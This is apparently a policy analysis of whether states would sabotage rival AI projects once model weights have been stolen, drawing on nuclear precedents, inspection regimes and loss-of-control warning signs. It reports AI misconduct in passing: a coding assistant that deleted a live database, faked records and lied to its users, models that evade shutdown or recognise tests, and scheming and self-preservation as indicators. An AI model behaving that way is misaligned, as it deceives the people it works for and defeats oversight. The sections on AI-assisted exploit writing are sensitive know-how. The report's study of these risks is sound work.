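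Criminals are already using much weaker models. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers combine freely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use one such program, Artex, which was reportedly used to break into the European Commission in October.

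None of these attacks came close to a catastrophe. The attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, their programs were easy to detect, and the NCSC thinks ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it has seen. But the attacks do show what thieves would do with a stolen model, because criminals and hackers who work for governments quickly use capable models to attack people once they can get them.

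### What it costs to run

A thief who already has the weights can attack very cheaply. The typical run against Zero Energy cost $168, so a million dollars would pay for nearly 6,000 like it. AISI's comparison of open and closed models suggests how far prices can fall. A hacking exercise of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4 Pro, though V4 Pro was much worse at hacking than Opus. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but a thief's costs would depend on its hardware and how well it used it.

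The hardware is a bigger obstacle than the price per run. If each weight takes up one byte, a model the size of Kimi K3 needs 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than a single AI chip has. A great power could easily afford the hardware, and a pariah state or a rich gang could buy or rent enough machines for a few copies. A small terrorist group would find it harder, and renting the machines could attract attention. Even one copy can work day and night, so a shortage of chips limits how many attacks a thief can run at once more than it limits how bad a single attack could be.

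### Biological misuse

Evidence on biological weapons is much thinner, although many of the worst scenarios involve them. The main fear is that a model could supply expertise that a terrorist group lacks. When the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993, nobody died, because the cult had used a vaccine strain. A competent adviser would have spotted the mistake. But a group with a stolen model would still need materials, equipment and people with practical laboratory skills to grow the organism.

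The recent evidence mostly concerns whether safeguards would still work after a model is stolen. In October, AISI reported on a method for making open-weight protein models safer. These AI systems are trained on biological data instead of ordinary text, and the method is to leave dangerous material out of that data. AISI found this effective and selective, but not necessarily durable if the model is trained further. A thief with suitable data might therefore be able to restore some of the missing material. This makes the safeguard less reassuring, but it doesn't show that the thief could make a working weapon.

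The case for a high p for terrorists therefore rests on hacking and biology. The evidence is good for hacking and weak for biology, but the worst biological outcomes would probably be deadlier. A state that considered an attack mainly because of bioterrorism would be relying on a number that nobody has measured.

### Whether wider access helps defenders

The formula leaves out any good a holder might do. In hacking particularly, the abilities that help an attacker find a flaw can also help defenders find it and fix it. If enough defenders have good models, each thief is less dangerous, and P might rise much less than in the example.

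There is some evidence for this. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) reported that the developers of Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core in a month. The head of the NCSC credited AI with enabling people to find and fix flaws faster than ever, but warned of a possible unprecedented rise in attacks. Dave Chismon, another NCSC official, had argued in September that AI would help attackers more for now, because defenders could not yet use it as freely. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) noted that software makers had by then been issuing fixes at a record rate for months without a comparable rise in attacks. The NCSC reported a marked rise two months later.

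In the example, an early attack would stop being worthwhile only if defences prevented about four in five of the catastrophes that the thieves would otherwise cause. That would be difficult, but it may be possible against hackers, since most of the attacks the NCSC has seen were preventable. It would be harder against a pathogen, because a vaccine takes much longer to distribute than a software update.

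Theft also doesn't give defenders access to a model the way publication does. Hospitals and power companies can use a published model, though so can criminals, and AISI counts private hosting and some kinds of safety research among the benefits of open weights. A stolen model goes only to the spy's employer. Defenders benefit from the period in which they can use the best closed models and attackers can't, and a theft cuts that period short. A developer that discovered a theft could respond by giving many more defenders access at once, but an undetected theft wouldn't prompt it to.

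## Whether sabotage is futile once copies have been stolen

In the running example, attacking the developer after the theft did only about half as much good as harm, because three other holders still had the model. That calculation left out the option of attacking those holders too. It also included only the danger from the existing model, although the developer would probably be training a better one by then. Whether sabotage still makes sense after a theft depends on what the state wants to achieve.

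### Three aims of sabotage

A state may want to stop a rival from training its next model, eliminate a model that already exists, or keep people from using it. For each aim, the state would have to destroy or block access to different things.

| Aim | What the state has to destroy or deny | Does theft defeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the next model | Large clusters of chips, their power, the supply of new chips and, as far as possible, staff and know-how | Mostly not, although a thief with large clusters becomes a second target |
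| Eliminate an existing model | Every copy of the weights, including backups and versions saved during training | Almost completely |
| Prevent an existing model's use | The chips and power that each holder needs to run it | Yes for use on a small scale, much less for use on a huge one |

These differences arise mainly because training a model takes far more hardware than running it. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window*, a paper from MIRI, that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) to train, but only a few to run. Cutting off a city's electricity would stop a training cluster, but a thief could run a few GPUs on a diesel generator. Driving away the developer's staff would slow down the next model but would not affect the finished one, which runs without them.

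Preventing use is a more realistic aim for a state that fears its rival's power than for one that fears a catastrophe. Suppose a model needs ten chips per running copy and the rival has 100,000 chips, enough for 10,000 copies. An attack that destroyed 99% of the chips would leave the rival with enough for only 100 copies. It could no longer replace whole research institutes with AI, so a state that feared domination would be much safer. But even one copy would be enough to design a pathogen.

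### Why destroying every copy fails

Suppose a state finds and destroys each copy with probability d, independently of the others. Its chance of eliminating all n copies is dⁿ. If d is 0.9, that chance is 59% for five copies, 35% for ten and 12% for twenty. To have a 90% chance of eliminating all twenty, the state would need a 99.5% chance of finding and destroying each one.

A d of 0.9 is very generous, because the state first has to learn that a copy exists. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. That may mean nobody has stolen any, or that thieves have kept their thefts secret. A state would have little way of knowing how many copies to look for.

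The number of copies could also grow during the search. A file the size of Kimi K3, at 2.8 terabytes, takes less than 40 minutes to copy over a connection of ten gigabits per second. Barnett points out that many copies exist even before a theft, because developers train a model on many chips at once and save numerous versions along the way.

The assumption of independence could be wrong in either direction. If a thief keeps all its copies in one building, a single raid might destroy them all. If it hides copies somewhere the state's spies never think to check, they might miss all of those copies.

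A state also cannot solve the problem by forcing the holders to delete their copies. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, because a government that had deleted everything might be unable to prove it. Tamper-proof logs would help, but someone might still extract the weights by measuring the chips' physical behaviour, and the developer could do this more easily than any outsider. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) discusses hardware that would physically protect the weights and could help states verify each other's commitments. If a model never left such hardware, eliminating it would be feasible again, but the protection would have to be in place before the first theft.

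A model that could copy itself would be even harder to eliminate. Barnett describes future systems that might obtain computing power, move to new servers and adapt to attempts to shut them down. The paper cites a RAND report on extreme countermeasures, such as shutting down the global internet or setting off electromagnetic pulses at high altitude to disable electronics on the ground. Even these might fail, since some data centres are shielded against such pulses.

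Destroying only some of the copies can still be worthwhile. In the earlier example, four holders had a combined 20.4% risk of causing a catastrophe. If each has five copies and d is 0.9, the state has only a 12% chance of destroying all twenty. But it has a 59% chance of destroying all five belonging to any given holder, which cuts the combined risk to 8.7% if holders who still have copies don't resupply those who have lost theirs. If the state finds and destroys each copy only half the time, the combined risk falls only to 19.8%. Hunting for copies is therefore futile mainly because they are hard to find, and a state with exceptionally good spies might reasonably attempt it against weak holders, though it could hardly do so against a nuclear-armed thief.

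### A stolen copy as a snapshot

Someone who favours sabotage can accept that the theft of a model can't be undone and still want to attack the clusters used to train AI. Making a stolen model much more capable usually takes another large training run, which needs thousands of chips in places that satellites can see. If the attacking state could disable those clusters, in the thief's country as well as the developer's, the danger would stay close to what the stolen model already poses.

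This argument is strong if the state mainly fears superintelligence and the stolen model falls well short of it. The thieves would have a model with the skills of a capable hacker or a knowledgeable biologist, and the world would have more time before anyone built something that could overpower an army. If the stolen model can already do what the state fears, the argument is weak.

A thief can also improve the snapshot a little without a large cluster, by giving it better software tools, training it further on a narrow task, or letting it work on each problem for longer. Barnett mentions that a model might reach dangerous abilities through the last of these, known as inference scaling, without more training, though reaching them this way might itself take a large cluster.

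The snapshot argument is weakest for models that can automate AI research. Barnett warns that such a model could make rapid progress on better training methods simply by running. A thief could then use the stolen copy to find ways of training its successor on fewer chips, and to stop the successor, the state would have to stop the thief from using the copy. Needing chips to test ideas would still slow the thief down. But METR already thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, so the argument may not hold for much longer.

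### How long the snapshot stays dangerous

A stolen model can stop mattering because defences improve until it can do little harm, or because so many people have equally good models that one more copy makes no difference. Recent evidence suggests that equally good models become widely available quickly.

*Open-weight models*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates how far open-weight models trail closed ones. The best open-weight model for hacking in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. On Epoch's general index of ability, the lag averaged four months between January and May. In 2025, Epoch found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

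Destroying stolen copies therefore gains a state time only until an equally capable open model is published. Suppose that happens six months after the theft, and the state needs four months to discover the theft, locate the copies and attack. Even if it destroys every copy, it keeps the abilities from the thieves for only two months, which is a small benefit for risking war. It would gain more time if the thieves had taken an unreleased internal model, because Epoch measures its lags against public models.

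But a model that is half a year behind the frontier can still do damage. Epoch's researchers had GLM-5.3 analyze security fixes for Firefox that were public but had not yet reached users in an update. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser. Each attack needed only one click from the victim and cost about $1,000 to produce. A thief with an old model could try the same with next month's fixes, because the model can analyze information about flaws found after it was trained.

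The abilities also get cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of 10 to 1,000 each year, and another that it falls by a factor of 24.5 a year on one mathematics test but only 3.23 on another. If the price of hacking fell at even the slowest of these rates, the typical $168 break-in by GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $52 a year later. Much of that saving comes from newer, more efficient models, so the thief's copy wouldn't get cheaper to run as quickly. But more people could afford hacking that only the thief and the developer could do before.

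Sabotage that delayed the next model would lengthen the defenders' head start, which AISI calls preparation time, only if the defenders' own models kept running. An attack on an American data centre might stop the models that hospitals and software companies were using to find their own security flaws.

In biology, where defences improve more slowly, a stolen copy could remain dangerous for much longer. A model that could reliably guide a terrorist group through making a pathogen this year could probably still do so in five years. Its advice wouldn't become wrong just because a better model existed, though new vaccines, better screening of DNA orders or tighter control of laboratory supplies might make the group's job harder.

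### The clusters that remain to attack

Large clusters are much easier to attack than stolen copies. Barnett notes that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of AI chips, weighted by performance. That makes an attack on training practical for now, but several trends are making one harder.

One problem is distributed training, in which a developer spreads a training run over many smaller sites. Leading companies and smaller groups continue to publish better methods for doing this. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for the suspicious data traffic that such a run might produce, though a competent adversary might disguise it. Smuggled chips are another problem. They leave few records, so a state might destroy every cluster it knew about and still miss an important one.

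Better training methods also reduce the size of the cluster a developer needs. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. At the slow rate, a model that takes 100,000 GPUs today would take about 3,700 in three years, assuming the same chips and the same length of training. At the fast rate, it would take fewer than 30 in two years. Spies and satellites might still find a cluster of 3,700 GPUs, but one of fewer than 30 would fit in a small room.

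A country can also replace the chips it loses. Suppose its stock of AI chips doubles every year, and an attack destroys 90% of the stock without disrupting deliveries of new chips. A year later, the country has 1.1 times its pre-attack stock instead of twice that stock, which puts it about ten months behind schedule. After two years it has 3.1 times instead of four times, and is only about four months behind. The country never gets back the research time it loses, but the delay to its chip stock shrinks quickly.

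A state that wanted a longer delay would have to attack chip factories, since only a few produce nearly all high-end AI chips. But that would hurt many countries besides the target, perhaps including the attacker. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports an estimate that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. China has the most obvious reason to slow the leader down, yet it would probably suffer more from a chip shortage. Destroying a factory also wouldn't stop a developer from training a model on chips it already had.

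### What the Khan network left behind

Nuclear smuggling offers a precedent for designs that outlast the programme that used them. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to Urenco, a European uranium-enrichment company. He took home designs for its centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate out the kind of uranium a bomb needs. The designs became the basis of Pakistan's enrichment programme, and Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

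In October 2003, Western governments diverted the *BBC China*, a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Two months later, Libya agreed to give up its nuclear weapons programme, and American, British and international experts dismantled it. None of this affected the centrifuges in Iran, which had received drawings from Khan's network in 1987. Swiss investigators then found digital designs for a nuclear weapon on computers belonging to the Tinners, a family of engineers who had worked with Khan. The Swiss government had the files destroyed, but nobody could confirm that no other copies existed.

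The Swiss files are the closest parallel to stolen weights, because anyone with access could copy them too. But a buyer of the files would still have had to build a weapon. Iran received the drawings in 1987 and did not announce until 2006 that it had enriched uranium to the level used in power reactors. Libya bought designs and parts for years and never produced enriched uranium on a useful scale. Someone who steals weights, however, gets the finished product. Making a second copy takes almost no work, whereas the uranium for a second bomb takes as much enrichment as the uranium for the first.

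A. Q. Khan's customers had his centrifuge designs but still needed large plants, specialised parts and years of practice to enrich uranium, so other states had something to intercept, dismantle or bomb even after the designs had spread. Training a new frontier model is similar, because a developer that has lost its cluster still has its know-how but needs tens of thousands of chips to use it. Running a stolen model is much less like enriching uranium, because it takes only a few chips, in hardware that looks like any other office server.

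The comparison also fails because centrifuge designs stay valuable longer than AI models. Iran was still using descendants of Khan's 1970s centrifuge in the 2020s, and other countries still found them hard to build, so preventing one sale of the designs could matter for decades. A stolen AI model may have free competitors within a year, so destroying it usually matters for months.

### What is left of the threat

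In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed an international moratorium on frontier AI whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". As MIRI points out in its essay on MAIM, the proposal assumes that a successful attack would stop the dangerous system. That assumption is false if thieves have already copied the model, and a rival can work this out as easily as the state making the threat.

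Wildeford and Delaney argue that a state can't credibly threaten sabotage unless it is confident the attack would succeed. Theft makes that confidence harder to justify, because an attack might destroy all its targets and still leave the danger from the stolen copies. A developer might even cite those copies as a reason not to attack it.

Theft does less to undermine the threat to sabotage the next model. Hendrycks and Khoja ask only that MAIM delay the most destabilising AI development for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify more reliably. That goal can still be met after a theft, as long as the thieves can't use the stolen copies to build a successor in secret. But the state making the threat would have to direct it at every country able to train a successor, including the thief's, and if its own spies had stolen the model, another state would be targeting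 its clusters.

Once a model has been stolen, states may shift their pressure to whoever has it. If a government stole it, other states could threaten to hold that government responsible for any harm done with its copy. This might persuade it to guard the copy carefully, which would be more useful than demanding a deletion that nobody could check. But the threat requires evidence of who stole the model and whose copy did the damage.

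States may also put pressure on hosts, such as a cloud company whose rented chips are running a stolen model. The company may not know what its customer is doing, but it has a business to protect and could cut the customer off. If the thief uses only a handful of rented servers, other states are unlikely to notice them unless they track small clusters as well as large ones, which no state could do worldwide on its own. Bombing the data centre would be absurd in most cases, since it might belong to a neutral country and serve thousands of innocent customers, and the thief could have another copy running elsewhere the same day.

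## Telling a dangerous project from a safe one

Before a state threatens or attacks a rival's project, it has to decide whether the project is dangerous. A state that fears the rival's power mainly needs to know how capable the rival's AI is and how quickly it is improving. A state that fears a shared catastrophe also needs to know how careful the rival is, which is much harder to see from abroad.

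An AI project's capability depends partly on large physical infrastructure. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) mentions power consumption, satellite images, hiring, publications and supply-chain movements as evidence outsiders might use to work out a lab's development schedule. None of these would show whether anyone was checking what the lab's AI agents did.

A spy inside the lab could report on its current work but would still have to guess at the consequences. Delaney points out that espionage is much better at tracking current work than at predicting the effects of an unprecedented technology. When governments can't predict those effects, they tend to assume what they fear. Panda and James McKeon (2026) argue in *Trust, but P(verify)* that the worse a technology's possible consequences are, the harder it is for governments to leave the worst case out of their planning.

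### Warning signs and who can see them

The most systematic list of warning signs comes from *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a paper from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. The paper adapts a method that American intelligence agencies used in the Cold War to get early notice of missile launches and military build-ups. It distinguishes indicators, which are behaviours to watch for, from indications, which are evidence that the behaviours are happening. Its seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without permission, pursuing a goal that only looked right in training, and drifting away from safe behaviour.

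The paper also proposes warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 1, the behaviours appear only in research and controlled tests. Levels 2 and 3 cover isolated and then repeated incidents in real use. At level 4, incidents are widespread and have done measurable harm. At level 5, the operators have lost control and nothing they try restores it. The paper takes no position on the current level.

Most of the evidence would be in the developer's own records. It could include gaps in a model's written reasoning, unusual requests for access to other systems, or unlogged changes to the model. Even the people using a system can miss the signs. In a 2025 case that Tkeshelashvili and her co-authors describe, an AI coding assistant deleted a live database, created more than 4,000 fake user records that hid the loss, and falsely told its users they could not restore the data.

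A foreign government would have to rely on cruder signs about the project as a whole. The table lists four.

| Warning sign | Evidence inside the lab | What outsiders might observe |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems doing AI research | Agents start experiments with few human approvals | Growing use of computing power with little hiring; researchers' public remarks |
| Weak oversight | Nobody reads the monitoring logs | Vague or missing safety reports; complaints from former staff |
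| Incidents | Internal reports and records of what agents did | Victims' accounts; unusual internet traffic from the lab |
| Weak security | Unguarded backups, shared passwords | How easily the state's own hackers get in |

All four can mislead. A lab that investigates its incidents and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that never checks, and under the warning levels a lab that looked for nothing would stay at level 0. Automated research is hard to recognise because the chips use electricity whether people or AI systems design the experiments. A reader commenting on Hendrycks (2025), *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, imagined a cluster of chips hidden in a mine and doubted that outsiders could tell whether it was still catching up with ChatGPT or had gone far beyond human research.

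Weak security is the easiest warning sign for a foreign state to check, because its spies can try to break in. But if a leading intelligence agency succeeds, that shows only that the lab falls short of SL5. To find out whether a criminal gang could get in too, the agency would have to limit itself to a gang's methods.

### Why most alarms may be false

Even fairly good warning signs can produce mostly false alarms if dangerous projects are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of suspected projects are dangerous, and that a state's analysts flag 80% of the dangerous projects but also 10% of the safe ones. About 70% of the flagged projects would then be safe.

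Out of 1,000 suspect projects, 50 would be dangerous, and the analysts would flag 40 of them. They would also flag 95 of the 950 safe ones. Only 40 of the 135 flagged projects, or about 30%, would be dangerous. No state will have 1,000 frontier projects to assess, but if it flagged a single project, the chance that the project was dangerous would also be about 30%.

In general, if b is the share of suspect projects that are dangerous, h the share of dangerous projects that analysts flag and a the share of safe projects that they flag, the chance that a flagged project is dangerous is

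bh / (bh + (1 − b)a)

If the analysts caught every dangerous project, the chance that a project they flag is dangerous would rise only from 30% to 34%. Halving their false alarms instead would raise it to 46%, so they would gain more from getting better at recognising safe projects.

A frightened government is likely to tell its analysts to flag anything doubtful. Suppose 5% of projects are dangerous. If the analysts caught 95% of those but also flagged 30% of the safe ones, only about 14% of the flagged projects would be dangerous.

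Suppose that a dangerous project has a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe and a safe one has none. Before the analysts report, P is 1.25%. Under the original assumptions, a flag raises P almost sixfold, to 7.4%. With f = 0.6 and S = 200 as before, and no fear of the rival's power, the gain from attacking is 0.6 × 0.074 × 200 = 8.9. This is still below the cost of 10, so the state does better to look for more evidence.

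Nobody knows the real figures. Engineers can measure how often an instrument gives a false alarm, but analysts have no past AI catastrophes against which to check their warnings about labs. If a government claims to be 90% sure that a foreign project is dangerous, that figure is therefore a judgement.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

A government may also mistake one kind of danger for another. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times with different players over two months from spring 2025. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former American officials and the rest were analysts. They played the president's senior national security advisers and had two hours to deal with a crisis.

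In the first turn, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Reports of similar attacks arrive from around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and started taking over factories, and their motives are unknown.

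The players wanted very different responses depending on whom they blamed:

- If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war. They wanted an assertive response that would also forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it.
- If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks and stop it from spreading.

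The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help. The players found some steps worth taking regardless of who was to blame, including strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. But they said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses. They asked for better ways to trace an AI agent to its owner and to tell an accident from an attack, and all four groups wanted a back channel to China.

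A two-hour game with only American players is weak evidence of what governments would do. However, the conflict between the responses would be just as real in an actual crisis, and some things would be harder. The organisers told the players the answer after a week of game time, but real investigators might need months. Tracing the agents to a Chinese lab wouldn't settle the matter either, because the lab might have lost control of them and China might be a victim too. A state considering preventive action has even less evidence, because the catastrophe it fears hasn't happened.

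### What a thief can learn from its copy

A government can get better evidence by stealing the model. With the weights, it can test for itself whether the model can break into a network or help design a pathogen. The players in the RAND exercise similarly wanted to capture and study copies of the rogue AI.

The results could reassure the state that stole the model or alarm it. Suppose analysts have already flagged the project, which puts the chance that it is dangerous at 30%. The state then tests the stolen copy, and the test is as accurate as the analysts' assessment but makes unrelated errors. If the model fails, the chance that the project is dangerous rises to 77%. If it passes, the chance falls to 9%. On the earlier figures, the gain from an attack would be 23.1 if the model failed and 2.6 if it passed, compared with a cost of 10.

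These gains depend on the attack removing the danger, so they apply only to the rival's next model, before anyone copies it. The state would then be judging the new model by tests of the old one.

A pass is also less reassuring than it looks, because the model may have recognised the test. Tkeshelashvili and her co-authors doubt that one-off audits reliably show how a model behaves in real use. If dangerous models passed half the time instead of a fifth, a pass would lower the chance of danger only to 19%.

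The thief would probably learn more about misuse than about loss of control. It could find out what the model would help a terrorist do, but the weights alone don't show what permissions the developer gives its agents or whether anyone watches them. A model that looks frightening with its refusals removed may be fairly safe if the developer monitors it closely. Good behavior in the thief's tests also wouldn't rule out danger, since the developer may be running the model as thousands of agents with access to real systems.

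Evidence from a stolen copy is also hard to use, because a thief that discovers a dangerous flaw can't openly warn the developer without admitting the theft. The developer might ignore an anonymous warning.

### Whether a lab can be too secure

If spying can reassure a rival, a lab with perfect security might make war more likely. Delaney therefore recommends against SL5 for people who prefer mutual sabotage to an American race. Rivals that can watch a project and disrupt it with a cyberattack are less likely to use missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja also think poor visibility could lead states to attack too early or by mistake.

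The argument works best for a careful developer, because rivals who can see its precautions are less likely to mistake its project for a dangerous one. A careless developer that let rivals see its work would give them better evidence for attacking. That might be good for the world if the attack prevented a catastrophe, but it wouldn't make war less likely.

The obvious objection is that weak security also lets in more dangerous thieves. In 2024, Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* described leading labs as barely able to keep out amateur hackers, let alone North Korea. China could see much of the work at such a lab, but so could almost anyone else.

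Delaney's recommendation concerns only SL5, though, so a lab could follow it and still keep out most attackers. Hendrycks similarly argues that protection against non-state thieves and disgruntled employees, at SL3 or SL4, matters much more than the daunting task of keeping out a superpower. The earlier example with three thieves supports this priority. Keeping out everyone but the great power would cut P from 20.4% to 6.9%, while also keeping out the great power would cut it by much less, from 6.9% to 2%.

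But a lab can't ensure that only a responsible state exploits a weakness in its security. Another state might find the same way in, or buy it from a hacker. Someone who can read the weights may also be able to change them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* argues for very strong security partly because hostile states or other bad actors might otherwise manipulate advanced AI systems. If a spy secretly altered a model, its developer would be more likely to lose control of it.

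Delaney's argument therefore supports letting rivals see more, but it does little to justify leaving the weights badly guarded. Agreed inspections might give rivals similar information without letting them copy anything.

### Three inspections or seven

Inspections have their own problems, which Daley illustrates with the talks on banning nuclear tests. In early 1963, instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted the right to visit suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had offered three inspections a year, and Washington asked for seven. The two sides never agreed, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

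Daley calls both numbers political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The American negotiator's account, in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (Dean, 1963), suggests that science played a larger part. Dean recalled that the United States had at first wanted one inspection for every five unidentified events, a ratio that no seismologist could have proved right. Soviet scientists estimated that there were no more than 60 such events a year, and American scientists estimated more, so the formula gave 12 to 20 inspections. Research on detection then helped Dean reduce the request to between eight and ten.

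Neither three inspections nor seven could have proved that the Soviet Union wasn't cheating. Suppose five of 60 unidentified events were secret tests and inspectors chose sites at random. Their chance of visiting at least one test site would be 23% with three inspections and 47% with seven. If there were only one secret test, the chances would be 5% and 12%. Real inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious events, but they would still be much more likely to catch a long series of tests than a single one. This is a serious problem for AI, because one secret training run might be enough to produce a dangerous model.

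Soviet leaders feared that inspectors would spy. In his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) offered to accept any reasonable precautions against spying, but acknowledged that a suspicious event might occur near a sensitive military site. Khrushchev replied that inspections were unnecessary and that he was allowing a few only for the sake of an agreement.

Inspectors of AI projects would face the same conflict between checking a project closely and protecting its other secrets. Vaynman and Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* that this conflict is worst when a weapon looks like a civilian product, so that inspectors need close access, and the technology is so widely used that close access exposes other secrets. Daley thinks AI computing falls between missile silos, which are easy to recognise, and biotechnology, where the same tank might produce beer, vaccines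 or weapons. A large cluster of chips is easy to find, but it may serve chatbot users, spies and the army at once. Records meant to show that a training run stayed within an agreed limit might also reveal how fast a lab works and where it is short of chips. The inspected state therefore holds information back, and its rival becomes more suspicious and demands more of it.

Domestic opponents of an agreement can also use the remaining doubt. During the test-ban debate, opponents of the ban pointed out that a country might muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. The method was real, but nobody knew how practical it was. Panda thinks politics, more than technology, has been the main obstacle to nuclear verification and probably will be for AI too.

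Even a successful inspection would only partly show whether a project is dangerous. Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size. Inspectors could check these declarations against chip records, but the size of a run is only a rough guide to its danger because training methods keep improving. According to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*, arms control methods relied on measuring physical objects and cannot confirm how a model will behave.

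Inspectors may have more success checking how a developer works. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain the development process in ways that independent auditors can check. An auditor might confirm, for instance, that two people had to approve every large training run and that monitoring covered every agent. Such a finding would be direct evidence of care, which satellites can't provide, but it would not prove the model was safe and could soon be out of date. Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, notes that outsiders may reasonably doubt whether a developer's assurances will stay true.

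The timing of detection matters as much as its accuracy. Daley says that inspectors who discover a forbidden training run only after someone has finished and copied the model learn about it too late to warn anyone. If spies are likely to steal a model within weeks of its completion, inspectors have to raise the alarm while it is still in training.

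## What past attacks on nuclear programmes and data centres show

No state is publicly known to have attacked a rival's AI project to stop it from building a dangerous model. The closest evidence comes from nuclear programmes, which governments have bombed, sabotaged or planned to bomb since the Second World War.

In most of the famous cases, the government considering an attack already had nuclear weapons, which counts against the argument that stealing a copy of a rival's AI model would calm a frightened state. The United States in the early 1960s, the Soviet Union in 1969 and (by most accounts) Israel in 1981 all had much more than their rivals were trying to build. They feared what a hostile government might do with even a few bombs, or that they would lose their freedom to threaten it, not that they would fall behind.

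Fear of a stronger rival did drive the earliest attacks, because the Allies worried that Germany would get the bomb first. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes their repeated attacks on a Norwegian plant that supplied the German programme with heavy water, which some reactors need. British commandos failed to destroy the plant in 1942. A bombing raid in November 1943 set production back by a few months, and in 1944 saboteurs sank a ferry carrying the heavy water away. Germany turned out to be far from building a bomb. The attacks added little to the burden of a war that was already under way, so they provide little evidence of what a state would risk in peacetime.

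### American plans against China's bomb

In the early 1960s the American government debated whether to destroy China's nuclear plants before they produced a weapon, and President Kennedy seriously considered it. According to Fuhrmann, the options included tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs. In July 1963 Kennedy told Averell Harriman, who was in Moscow to negotiate the test ban, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action, but Khrushchev showed no interest.

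American officials mostly feared that China would be reckless with a nuclear bomb. Mao Zedong had said in 1957 that socialism would survive a nuclear war even if half of humanity died. Officials also worried that a Chinese bomb would weaken American influence in Asia, which is a concern about relative power, but the United States already had thousands of warheads and nobody expected China to overtake it.

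Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued against attacking China's nuclear programme. He thought a small Chinese arsenal would hardly change the balance of power and that fear of American retaliation would keep China's leaders cautious. In September 1964 Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack. China tested one a month later. American analysts had expected the device to use plutonium, but it used uranium, so an attack based on their understanding of the programme might have missed the plant that produced the bomb's fuel.

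On the day of its 1964 nuclear test, China promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and it kept a small arsenal for decades. The Americans who wanted to attack its nuclear programme seem to have overestimated Mao's recklessness, though they could hardly have been sure of that at the time.

### Soviet threats in 1969

By 1969 China had nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union was considering an attack. In March, Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in the Ussuri River. In August, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union struck China's nuclear facilities.

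Moscow may have wanted mainly to frighten China into negotiating about the border. If so, the threat worked. China's leaders put their forces on alert, left Beijing for fear of an attack, and reopened border talks in October. But China continued its nuclear programme and sought protection from the United States, whose president visited Beijing in February 1972. Agreeing to talks was a minor concession for China, far smaller than giving up its nuclear weapons, which Moscow never came close to forcing it to do.

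The Soviet Union was much stronger than its target, so fear of a more powerful rival doesn't explain this case either. Although the Soviet Union did not attack, the case is the closest precedent for a strike between today's AI powers, because the target could have retaliated with nuclear weapons.

### Whether Osirak delayed or hastened an Iraqi bomb

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad. Iran had bombed it the year before, soon after Iraq invaded, but caused only minor damage. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said afterwards that Saddam Hussein would have produced several bombs and that another Holocaust would have followed. Begin feared that Saddam might use the bombs despite Israel's own nuclear arsenal.

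The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. It did not start a war, but it drew widespread condemnation because the reactor was officially civilian and under International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards.

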